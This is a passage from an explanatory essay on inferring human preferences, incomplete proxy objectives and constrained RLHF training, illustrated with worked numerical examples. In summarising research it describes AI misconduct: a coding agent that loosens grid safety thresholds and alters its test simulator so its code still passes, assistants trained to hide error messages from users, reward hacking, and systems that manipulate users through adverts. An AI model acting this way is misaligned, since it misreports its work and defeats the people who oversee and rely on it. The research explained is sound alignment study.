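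Being told that a mug is already yours is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but we cannot infer from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The time of the choice seems irrelevant, but that does not make choosing an apple more rational than choosing a chocolate bar.

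The same objection applies to many AI methods, because the split between reward function and planner has the same form as the one between inner agent and shell. In Evans and colleagues' program, for example, a diner's preferences are the values she would give to meals if she did not discount. If she eats the doughnut and enjoys it, we need a reason to give her preference from five steps away more weight than her preference at the door.

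Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as a household paying more than it has to when several companies sell the same electricity at different prices. Price ranks these options objectively. The herbal drops are a similar case if the man wants only to get well, because a trial can show whether they work. But there is no comparable way to rank apples against chocolate bars.

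One reply is to let people judge their own mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked participants which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, had them choose between lotteries and then showed them where their choices broke those axioms. Many then revised their choices to satisfy the axioms. This is good evidence that people regard some of their inconsistencies as errors. But someone who learns that she has valued a mug at two prices can become consistent by changing either one, so her revised choice may reflect a new preference rather than one she already had.

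### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies have to choose between conflicting evidence about their users. They often rank posts by predicted *engagement*, meaning clicks, likes, replies and shares, which treats engagement as a sign of what users want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this assumption in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), an audit of Twitter, now X. They compared posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for users with posts from a chronological feed, and asked the users about both.

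The algorithm showed people more emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose, so engagement was a poor guide to what they said they wanted, at least for politics.

Stated preferences may be no closer to what people really want than their clicks are, because people may understate how much they enjoy an argument when admitting it sounds bad. Infante and colleagues note that what people say about their own happiness depends on what they happen to be thinking about, so self-reports can be as unstable as choices. Milli and colleagues found that ranking posts by stated preferences would reduce the amount of angry and hostile content on the platform, but might also reinforce echo chambers.

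People's choices are even harder to interpret when the system observing them also influences them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a program that shows people manipulative adverts and infers from the resulting purchases that they love the product. The program may have a reason to manipulate people even if it assigns only a small probability to the desire it creates being genuine. If that desire is very easy to satisfy, creating it can still raise the total satisfaction the program expects to deliver.

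### How much has to be assumed?

A developer who only wants to predict behaviour does not need to separate wants from mistakes, because models of a person as a cake lover, a cake hater or a creature of habit all predict the same behaviour. A developer who wants to help must at least assume that people tend to move towards what they want. This assumption is weak, since it allows for many kinds of bias without specifying any, but it made a large difference in Shah and colleagues' simulations. Methods that learn biases from data must also assume that those biases stay the same across tasks.

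To correct false beliefs, the developer also needs an outcome that people uncontroversially want, such as more money or better health. The developer can then use bets and known goals to find where a person's beliefs or plans go wrong. This is enough in the electricity bill example and probably in the herbal drops example.

The examples of mugs, snacks and news feeds require a stronger assumption, about which of a person's conflicting choices should count. A developer can avoid this assumption by leaving the options unranked, as Bernheim and Rangel do, but an assistant ordering a snack for someone must still choose a snack. It could follow the choice she made when she was not hungry, her most recent choice, or the one she says she would prefer. Her behaviour cannot show which of these rules is right, although she may have views about that.

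Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and that these judgements often agree. Since their theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour. An AI system might learn these assumptions from human judgements. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. A developer would still have to decide whose judgements to use, and whether to collect them before or after people hear such an argument.

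## What happens when some of what people value is not observed?

The methods so far all start from something a person did or said, but much of what people value leaves no evidence of this kind. The lunch customer may enjoy the clean air outside, but air has no price, so it doesn't appear on her receipts. She may care whether the lunch counter is still there in ten years, but nobody will ever offer her that choice. She would object if the kitchen let the fish get warm, but she can't see into the kitchen. She may also dislike the plastic trays, but nobody has thought to ask her.

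### Asking about things that have no price

Economists estimate the value of unpriced goods with *stated-preference surveys*, which ask people what they would pay or choose. A government that wants to know what a wetland is worth might ask households whether they would vote to restore it if doing so raised their taxes by a certain amount. This is called *contingent valuation*. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) examines the common version with a single yes-or-no question, which analysts treat as a vote in a hypothetical referendum.

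Suppose 73% of households say yes at $20, 50% at $40 and 27% at $60. The log-odds of a yes are then about 1, 0 and −1, which fall on a straight line, as the logit formula predicts. The typical household seems to value the wetland at $40.

But nobody in the survey has to pay. To find out how much this matters, researchers compare hypothetical answers with real payments. In one procedure, a person states the most she would pay for a product, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she must buy at that price. Overstating her figure could force her to pay more than the product is worth to her, and understating it could stop her from buying at a price she was willing to pay, so she does best to state her true maximum.

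Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 such studies and found that hypothetical answers were 21% too high on average. The gap was larger for more valuable products. One likely reason is that a budget limits what people can pay but not what they can say they would pay. Indirect surveys, in which people choose between products that differ in price and other features, overstated real payments by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions did, although many researchers had expected them to do better.

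The gap tends to be wider for public goods such as environmental protection. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) cites one meta-analysis that put it at 35% and another at 200%. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* found, from 462 observations in 87 studies, that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of about two. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* found that hypothetical amounts were on average 3.2 times the real ones across 159 comparisons. Depending on which estimate we use, the $40 wetland is worth between $13 and $30 to the typical household.

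Better surveys can narrow the gap. Researchers can warn people about the tendency to exaggerate, or count a yes only if the person is sure of it. They can also stress that the answers will have consequences, which reduced the gap by 95% in a meta-analysis reported in Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story*.

Whitfill and Slocum's labellers also said what they would pay for better chatbot answers without having to pay it. Inflating every amount by the same factor would have done no harm, because only the ratios between prompts matter. But if people exaggerate more about valuable things, as Schmidt and Bijmolt found, the ratios will be wrong. Fitzgerald similarly points out that people might state a realistic price for a plain food product and still exaggerate how much more they would pay for the same product with a sustainability label.

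### Leaving one attribute out

Surveys can't help with things that nobody thought to ask about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when an AI system optimises an objective that omits such things. In their model, the world has L attributes, and a person wants more of each. A shared constraint limits how much of them there can be at once, as a budget limits what a shopper can buy. The designer gives the system a *proxy*, an objective that stands in for the person's utility function but includes fewer than L attributes. The system then changes the world step by step to increase the proxy.

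Suppose there are three attributes, a, b and c, and 30 units of resources to divide between them. The person's true utility is

ln a + ln b + ln c

Lagrange's method gives 10 units to each, for a utility of 6.91. But the designer forgets c, so the system maximises ln a + ln b. It can't reduce c below 0.1, perhaps because of a physical limit. If it starts with 2 units each of a and b and 26 of c, and always keeps a and b equal, the results are:

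| a and b (each) | c | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 1.39 | 4.64 |
| 6 | 18 | 3.58 | 6.47 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| 14 | 2 | 5.28 | 5.97 |
| 14.95 | 0.1 | 5.41 | 3.11 |

The proxy rises at every step, so a designer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress. True utility also rises at first, because the person had too little of a and b, but then falls below where it started. The person ends up as badly off as if she had only 8.45 units to divide evenly, so the omission is equivalent to losing more than two-thirds of her resources.

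The damage occurs because a, b and c share a budget. Cutting c leaves more of the budget for a and b, which raises the proxy, and the loss of c does not lower it. In the final state, a little more c would be worth about 150 times as much to the person as the same amount of a. If c had its own budget, cutting it would not raise the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy does not name is at its minimum in that state. If c were still above its minimum, the system could convert some of it into more a and increase the proxy, so it would not yet have settled. The proof assumes that the proxy rises with every attribute it names and that every attribute uses up some of the shared resource.

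They also work out when the loss can be unlimited. Suppose that, ignoring the minimum levels, the set of feasible states that give the person at least a certain utility is closed and bounded for every level of utility. Then any proxy that omits an attribute can push true utility below any number, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds. The example meets this condition. True utility ends at 0.81 if c can fall to 0.01, and at −1.49 if c can fall to 0.001.

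One of their examples is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best the system can do is 5 of each, for a total of 20. The designers specify only revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement, which is harder. Even if diversity and well-being fall no further than zero, revenue and engagement rise only to about 7.1 each, and the total drops to 14.1.

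### When an omission is harmless

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that the second theorem shows only what would happen if the minimum levels were low enough. In the example above, a law that kept c at 5 or more would leave 12.5 units each for a and b, and true utility would be 6.66, close to the best possible. A person who starts with very little of everything can also gain from optimizing an incomplete proxy, even if this eventually drives c to its minimum.

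Neth also points out that the theorem's condition rules out any utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. The product a × b × c ranks every division of the 30 units in the same way as the sum of logarithms, but it never falls below zero. Whether utility falls without limit therefore depends on which of the two functions we use, but under either one the person would be just as well off with 8.45 units.

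Sometimes the same choice maximizes both the proxy and true utility. Neth gives an example in which 5 units are divided between x and y, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. Spending all 5 units on y is best under both, because y can substitute for x and each unit of y adds twice as much true utility.

An omission can also be harmless if the named goods cannot be produced without the missing one. For example, a delivery company that rewards only deliveries still has to keep its vans running. Suppose every two units of a and b combined need one unit of c. A system that maximised ln a + ln b would then produce 10 units of each good, which is what the person wants. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem does not cover this case, because cutting c no longer frees up resources for a and b.

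Such protection can disappear as technology improves. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies the model to an AI system that runs an economy but omits something people need to survive, such as fresh water or oxygen. If supplying the named goods also supplies the missing one, people survive until the system discovers how to supply the named goods without it.

Goods that people want to *consume* together have the opposite effect. If someone wants exactly one cup of coffee with each box of sushi, maximizing a proxy that counts only cups would give her 50 cups and no sushi, and the coffee would be worthless to her.

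### Naming everything with the wrong weights

Even a proxy that rises with every attribute people care about may fail if it trades those attributes off at the wrong rates. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. If it puts too much weight on the number of meals, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

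In general, they prove that for any state in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing, some proxy of this kind reaches its highest value at or very near that state. If people would hate one of these states, a proxy that includes everything they value can still lead to it.

The loss depends on the size of the mistake, however. If the designer in our example remembers c but gives it half the correct weight, the system provides 6 units of c, and true utility is 6.76, only slightly below the best. If she gives it a hundredth of the correct weight, true utility is 3.50, almost as low as if she had left c out.

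Cross and colleagues also show that a proxy can agree with human values almost everywhere and still have its highest value at the worst possible state. They construct one by adding a thin spike to the true utility function at its lowest point. Random tests would almost never find the spike, but a powerful optimiser would seek it out. They acknowledge that this proxy is not natural, and their theorems show only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

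### Over-optimising a reward model

When developers train a language model, the proxy is usually a reward model, which misses, among other things, anything the raters' comparisons did not cover. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They fitted other reward models to its judgements and optimised against those. The gold model's score rose at first and later fell, like true utility in the table above. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the same pattern across RLHF, direct preference optimisation and methods that choose the best of several answers.

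Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how far more data postpones the problem. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, which they used to train reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated up to 8,192 answers and kept the one that the smaller model scored highest. Choosing from more answers means optimising harder. They found that the largest achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

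√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the selected answers depart from the model's usual ones. When the system picks the best of N answers, K is about ln N − 1.

If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of n answers is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above average, so each further improvement requires a much longer search. In the simplified model behind the formula, M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, the system is searching through more answers than its comparisons cover.

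More data therefore helps, but slowly. According to the formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable improvement by only about 40%. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on ln M fitted the results almost as well as one based on the square root of ln M, and both fitted far better than a straight line. The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested it with human raters, or by training a language model on the reward instead of using the reward to select among the model's answers.

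### Raters who see only part of the work

Collecting more comparisons doesn't help if the raters can't see what matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A user who sees no errors can't tell whether the installation worked or the assistant hid a failure.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 to the user, a visible failure is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −1 because she discovers it later. If she thinks a log without errors means success 80% of the time, she values such a log at 3.8. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she then prefers a hidden failure to a visible one 98% of the time, so training on her choices teaches the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because it makes the assistant's work look better than it is.

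A suspicious user causes a different problem. If she thinks a log without errors means success only 10% of the time, she values it at −0.4. She now usually prefers the honest failure, but she also undervalues successful installations that produce a short log. An assistant can convince her by printing every step it took, even if reading them all lowers the value of its work to her from 5 to 4. Lang and colleagues call it *overjustification* when an assistant makes a good impression in a way that leaves the user worse off. They prove that if training on what raters see leads to worse behaviour than training on what really happened, at least one of these two problems must be present.

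A developer who knew what raters believe when they see a short log could sometimes work out the raters' true values from their choices. In small experiments, taking these beliefs into account improved the results. But in other cases, several sets of values fit all the raters' choices, and relying on some of those sets would lead to very bad decisions. Lang and colleagues also cite research from 2024 in which language models learned to deceive evaluators who had limited information or time.

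### Updating the proxy and limiting change

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two ways to make an incomplete proxy safer. One is to forbid the system to change any attribute the proxy omits. Suppose the system starts with 5 units of each attribute and 15 unused units. If it must leave c at 5, it will divide the unused units between a and b, and true utility will rise from 4.83 to 6.66. This approach is difficult because the designer has to protect attributes she has not listed. Researchers have tried to do this by penalising any large change to the world, but this may also prevent useful changes.

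The other way is to update the proxy as the world changes. This fails if the system can waste resources, because it might destroy a lot of c for a tiny gain in a before anyone can react. If the system reduces unnamed attributes only when this helps the named ones, the designer can name the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource, let the system make small changes, and then choose the attributes again.

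Combining the two methods can lead to the best outcome. At each step, the designer names the attributes that currently matter most and least per unit, and the system changes only those two. Suppose the system starts with 2, 4 and 24 units of a, b and c. The designer first names a and c, and the system moves to 13, 4 and 13. She then names b and c, and it moves to 13, 8.5 and 8.5. True utility rises from 5.26 to 6.52 and then to 6.85, and further steps bring it as close as we like to the maximum of 6.91. But she has to know how much each attribute matters at every step, so the combined method helps with values that are hard to write down in advance, but not with harm that she can't see.

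In practice, developers update the proxy by collecting new feedback and retraining the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. Developers can also monitor training for signs that a model is exploiting the proxy. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2026) tested one such method. In language models, it caught 79% of cases, and about a quarter of its alarms were false. Using the alarms to correct training raised the rate at which people preferred the model's answers by 8.3 percentage points.

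Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, doubt that fixing one fault at a time will be enough for very capable systems. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and must minimise outages while passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but there are too many others to list in advance.

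They prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes would have to contain an impractical amount of information to be safe for a sufficiently capable agent to pursue. Their proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, or only about those in a group of similar outcomes. Reward models are useful because they generalise more widely than this, so a designer may have to provide less information than the theorem implies.

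Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a crude proxy can be useful if the system optimises it only gently. Cross and colleagues mention one way to do this, a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from, say, the top tenth of possible actions as ranked by the proxy. If only one in a thousand of all possible actions is disastrous, the chance of picking a disastrous one is then at most one in a hundred. A system that always picked the top-ranked action would have no such guarantee. But a quantilizer will usually miss the best action, even when the proxy is right.

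### Staying uncertain about the objective

A designer can also make the system uncertain about the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave this to future work, but cite Eckersley's argument that an AI system should always have some uncertainty about its objective.

Suppose the system thinks there is a 90% chance that the person cares only about a and b, and a 10% chance that she cares about c as well. Its expected utility is

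ln a + ln b + 0.1 ln c

and it is highest with about 14.3 units each of a and b and 1.4 units of c. If the person does care about c, her utility is 5.68 instead of the 3.11 she would get from a system that was certain. If she does not, protecting c costs her only about 0.1. A small doubt prevents most of the damage because the last few units of c are so valuable to someone who wants it.

Uncertainty also gives the system a reason to ask whether c matters, because knowing the answer before dividing the resources would raise its expected utility by about 0.2. A system certain of its proxy would expect to gain nothing from the answer, and would expect any correction to make things worse.

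However, the system has to compare utility functions whose units are arbitrary. If the designer multiplied the function that includes c by ten, that function would still rank every option the same way, but the system would provide more than four times as much c. The system also has to assign some probability to c mattering. If nobody thought of c, that probability is zero, and c falls to its minimum as it did before.

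## What do Lagrange multipliers do in AI training?

After fitting a reward model, a developer trains a language model to score well on it. Pushing that score too far makes the answers worse, as the previous section described, so developers subtract a penalty for changing the language model too much. Some also limit how harmful its answers may be. Developers then face a constrained choice like the lunch customer's, which Lagrange's method solves.

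### Reward minus drift

For a given prompt, a language model assigns a probability π(y) to every possible answer y. Training starts from a *reference model*, usually one that can already follow instructions, with probabilities π₀(y). The standard objective is to maximise

average reward − β · KL

where the average is over the new model's answers. KL stands for the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the new model has drifted from the reference:

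KL = sum over all answers of π(y) · ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The penalty is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows as the new model more often gives answers that the reference model rarely gave. The number β sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, which the reference model gives equally often. Answer A has a reward of 1, answer B has a reward of 0, and β is 1. A model that always gave A would get a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.69, for a total of 0.31. The unchanged reference model would get a higher total of 0.5.

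To find the best mixture, we use the fact that the probabilities must add up to 1 and give this requirement a multiplier μ. The first-order condition for each answer is

r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β − μ = 0

and solving it for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the odds of A over B are e to 1, so the best model gives A 73% of the time, and its total is 0.62. If the reference model gives every answer the same probability, this is the logit formula with β as the noise scale. The trained model then chooses between answers in the same way as a noisy human rater.

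We can also read β as a Lagrange multiplier. The same model maximises average reward among all models with a KL divergence of at most 0.11, and β is the rate at which that maximum rises as the limit increases.

### Skipping the reward model

Developers cannot use the formula directly, because calculating Z would mean scoring every possible text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around this. They rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the model:

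r(y) = β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z

Z is the same for any two answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula. The probability that a rater prefers A to B then depends only on how much more or less likely training has made each answer. A developer can adjust the language model directly until this formula predicts the raters' choices, using the same loss that would otherwise fit a reward model. In the example, raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model choose A 73% of the time, and the formula predicts this when the language model also gives A 73% of the time.

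Comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined for each prompt, but Rafailov and colleagues prove that its value does not affect which model is best.

A poor reference model can do harm, however. Suppose it gives A only 10% of the time. Training multiplies the odds of A by e, which raises its share to just 23%, so the model still usually gives the answer that people like less. With unlimited comparisons, direct preference optimisation and RLHF would both arrive at this 23%, so the fault lies in the objective they share, although *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents this as the case in which the two methods stop being equivalent. The paper's stronger point is that the training signal weakens as the preferred answer gains probability, so training can stall while the worse answer is still more likely. Yang and colleagues propose adding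 constraints that push the preferred answer's probability above the other's.

### The price of safety

Now suppose that answer A also does 1 unit of harm and B does none. The trained model gives the harmful answer 73% of the time, and the developer wants average harm to be at most 0.5. The Lagrangian is

L = average reward − β · KL − λ(average harm − 0.5)

For any fixed λ, this is the original objective with r(y) − λ · harm(y) replacing the reward, so the same formula solves it. Answer A has a net reward of 1 − λ. When λ is 1, both answers have a net reward of zero and the model gives each half the time, which just meets the limit. If the limit were 0.6, λ would be about 0.6. If it were 0.8, λ would be zero by complementary slackness, because the model already meets that limit.

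The multiplier measures how much reward the developer gives up per unit of harm prevented. Relaxing the limit from 0.5 to 0.51 raises the best attainable value of the objective by 0.0098, or almost 1 unit for each unit of harm allowed. At a limit of 0.6, the gain falls to about 0.6 units of reward per unit of harm, since the model has already drifted further towards A and further drift reduces the objective by more.

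### Raising the price until the limit holds

A developer does not know the right multiplier in advance, but can find it by adjusting λ after each round of training:

new λ = λ + step size × (average harm − limit)

If the result is negative, λ becomes zero. While the model exceeds the limit, the price of harm rises, and once the model is safer than it needs to be, the price falls. With a limit of 0.5 and a step size of 2, and with the best model for each multiplier, the example goes as follows:

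| Round | Multiplier | Share of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.46 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 57% |
| 4 | 0.86 | 53% |
| 5 | 0.93 | 52% |

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this method to language models in *Safe RLHF*. They asked raters to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, because a detailed answer to a dangerous question can be both more helpful and more harmful than a less detailed one. Raters agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. The researchers fitted a reward model to the helpfulness judgements and a *cost model*, which scores harm, to the harmlessness judgements.

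The researchers first wanted every answer to satisfy the limit, but this was too hard to enforce, so they applied it to the average across answers instead. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53% to 2.45%, and human evaluators found the answers more helpful. The researchers also wrote new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and added them to the training data, so the multiplier was not the only cause of the improvement.

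They also trained models with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Models trained with low weights were not safe enough, and those trained with high weights were not helpful enough. Even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the right multiplier leads to the same best model, so the advantage of adjusting the multiplier must come from finding the right value or from changing the value during training.

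### When the price does not settle

If the step size in the example is 10 instead of 2, the multiplier alternates between 0 and 2.31, and the share of harmful answers alternates between 73% and 21%. The safety of the final model then depends on when the developer stops training.

In real training, the language model makes only a small adjustment before the multiplier changes again, which can keep the two from settling. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which one side adjusts x to increase the product xy and the other adjusts y to reduce it. The solution is for both to be zero, but if both sides move at once, they circle around it and drift outwards. With a step size of 0.1, their distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per update. Standard methods guarantee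 good results only for the average of the models produced during training, but developers deploy the last one.

To fix this, they have each side predict the other's next move and respond to that prediction. They prove that the last model converges to the best one if the model can represent any set of probabilities. A real neural network gets only close to the best, and how close depends on the network's limitations and on errors in the estimates.

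According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a multiplier that reacts too slowly lets the model break the limit during training, while one that reacts too strongly makes the model overcautious. Some developers cap the multiplier. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a test of AI agents in clinical decisions, missing an urgent case counted as so harmful that the safety multiplier would have grown large enough to disrupt training, so the researchers capped it at 6. Under this cap, the developer will give up at most 6 units of reward to prevent one unit of harm, even if the model still exceeds the limit.

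A cap is harmless if it is higher than the value the multiplier has to reach. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a known result to find such a cap. If a model stays below the limit by some margin, the multiplier is at most the gap between that model's objective and the best permitted model's, divided by the margin. In the two-answer example, always giving B leaves a margin of 0.5 and lowers the objective by 1.19, so the multiplier is at most 2.39. If no model can meet the limit, no such bound exists and the multiplier rises forever.

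Changing the multiplier can also have no effect on what the model learns. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) examines GRPO, a common training method that scores several answers to a prompt and rescales each group's scores to the same spread. In the example, A's net score is 1 − λ and B's is 0. After rescaling, A leads B by the same amount whether λ is 0.1 or 0.9, so raising λ has no effect until it passes 1. *Safety as a Budget* keeps the multiplier out of the rescaling and corrects the bias in the harm scores, which reduced harm on new prompts from 8.9% under standard GRPO to 4.8%.

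### Setting the price after training

A developer can generate several answers and select the one with the highest reward minus λ times its harm score, without retraining the model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) show how to choose λ in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. They prove that as λ rises, the expected harm from the best model for each λ never rises. A program can therefore use a small set of sample prompts to find the right λ by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

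For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the right multiplier was 0.6. Smaller values violated the harm limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than necessary. The value of 0.6 applies only to this experiment because it depends on the scales of the reward and cost models. Fine-tuning with Safe RLHF still gave a better combination of helpfulness and safety, but it requires changing the model's weights.

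These results come from scoring the answers with other reward and cost models. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead, changing λ made little difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That is plausible, but another possibility is that the method mainly improves the kind of score it optimises.

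### Separate raters and the missing zero

Judgments of reward and harm can come from different people. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026), one group of raters represents a model's main users and another represents a group that needs protection. The developer maximises the first group's average reward while keeping the second group's above a minimum. In the earlier example of a college admissions chatbot, such a minimum could keep information about grants that low-income students need in the chatbot's answers, even if the majority prefers answers without it.

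However, comparisons do not show where zero is. Suppose raters only say which of the two answers in our example is more harmful. Harm scores of 1 and 0 fit their choices, but so do 3 and 2, or −1 and −2. A limit of 0.5 is impossible to meet with the second pair and has no effect with the third. Adding a constant to every score did not matter for direct preference optimisation, but here it can change which answers the limit allows.

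Latham and Moharrami point out that a limit relative to the reference model avoids this problem. Requiring the trained model to be no more harmful on average than the reference model gives a multiplier of 1 with all three pairs of scores. But this is a different requirement, and it is weak if the reference model is already harmful.

Another solution is to ask raters about single answers. Dai and colleagues had raters label each answer as safe or harmful, and trained the cost model to put the boundary between the two at zero. Liu and colleagues also ask for judgements of single trajectories, which their method needs to update the multiplier. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that comparisons can outweigh the labels in Dai and colleagues' cost model. Five answers have five labels but ten possible comparisons, so a safe answer that is repeatedly compared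 with even safer ones can be scored as harmful. They also found that the cost model reacts to keywords. It rated a refusal to help someone steal government data as unsafe, apparently because the refusal called the method "dangerous and unethical".

Errors in the two sets of scores also affect the multiplier. Latham and Moharrami prove limits on how far the resulting model can fall below the required minimum, and offer a more cautious version that is guaranteed to meet the minimum if their error bounds hold. The proofs assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the developer can calculate exact averages over all possible answers, which is rarely realistic for a chatbot.

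### The case for a fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues would also stop adjusting the multiplier. They use a fixed weight λ, but apply the penalty only to harm above the limit:

average reward − λ · max(0, average harm − limit)

They also add the usual penalty for drift. In the two-answer example with a limit of 0.5, every weight of 1 or more gives exactly the right model, because the penalty disappears once the model meets the limit. An ordinary penalty with a weight of 2 would reduce the harmful answer too far, to 27%. So the developer only needs to know that the weight is high enough, which a bound like Liu and colleagues' can establish.

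For rewards between −R and R, Pandit and colleagues state that a weight of at least R/ε keeps the excess harm below ε. If R is 1 and the developer will accept an excess of 0.01, the weight must be at least 100. Their experiments use a moderate weight without calculating R, so they do not rely on this guarantee. Human evaluators preferred their model in about 60% of comparisons, but Pandit and colleagues had also replaced the cost model, so this result alone does not show that a fixed penalty is better. With a fixed penalty, training near the limit also switches between the full penalty and none, which can make it unstable if the estimates of harm are noisy.

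### A budget and a harm limit

The mathematics matches the consumer's closely, but the quantities have different meanings:

| | Consumer | Language model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Utility | Average reward minus a penalty for drift |
| Limit | Income | Average harm |
| Source of the limit | What she can afford | The developer's decision |
| What each option uses up | Its price | Its harm score |
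| Multiplier | Utility from one more dollar | Reward from one more unit of harm |

A consumer with a budget of $100 cannot choose to have $120, but a developer does choose the harm limit, and that choice is a value judgement. In the example, choosing a limit of 0.5 instead of 0.6 amounts to choosing a multiplier of 1 instead of 0.6. Dai and colleagues set their limit at 0 in the first round and at −3 in the next two, on a scale where 0 separates safe answers from harmful ones. A developer who sets a limit is still weighing harm against helpfulness. The limit may be easier to judge than the multiplier, but the developer should still check the multiplier it implies.

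A consumer who always wants more spends her whole budget, and the best model similarly uses its whole allowance of harm whenever harm brings more reward. Reducing harm further below the limit has no value in the training objective. Gossen's second law also holds, so the model uses its allowance where it brings the most reward. Suppose half of all prompts are like the one in the example, and the harmful answer to the other half has a reward of 3. If average harm is limited to 0.5, the multiplier is 2, and the model gives the harmful answer to 27% of the first kind of prompt and 73% of the second. Average harm is exactly at the limit, but people who ask the second kind of question get little protection.

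Unlike a consumer who cannot spend money she does not have, a trained model can exceed its limit. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), AI agents have spending budgets, and each budget's multiplier rises when the share of runs that overspend exceeds a tolerance. If a budget's multiplier settles above zero and below the multiplier's cap, the agents overspend at exactly the tolerated rate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee even for average harm.

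The consumer also knows the prices, while a developer has only estimates of both reward and harm. If the cost model gave answer A a harm score of 0.5 instead of 1, measured harm would be only 0.37 without any constraint. The multiplier would stay at zero, and the model would still give the harmful answer 73% of the time. Dai and colleagues' cost models classified 96% of answers correctly in the first round but only about 85% in later ones, and training favours the harmful answers that the cost model misses. Harm that the cost model does not measure at all is not penalised, so only the penalty for drift limits how much of it training will allow in exchange for a little more reward.

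## Do AI agents choose as their users would?

Suppose the lunch customer gives an AI agent her $100 a month and asks it to buy her coffee and sushi. Consumer theory distinguishes whether the agent's choices are coherent, meaning that some utility function fits them, from whether that function represents her preferences.

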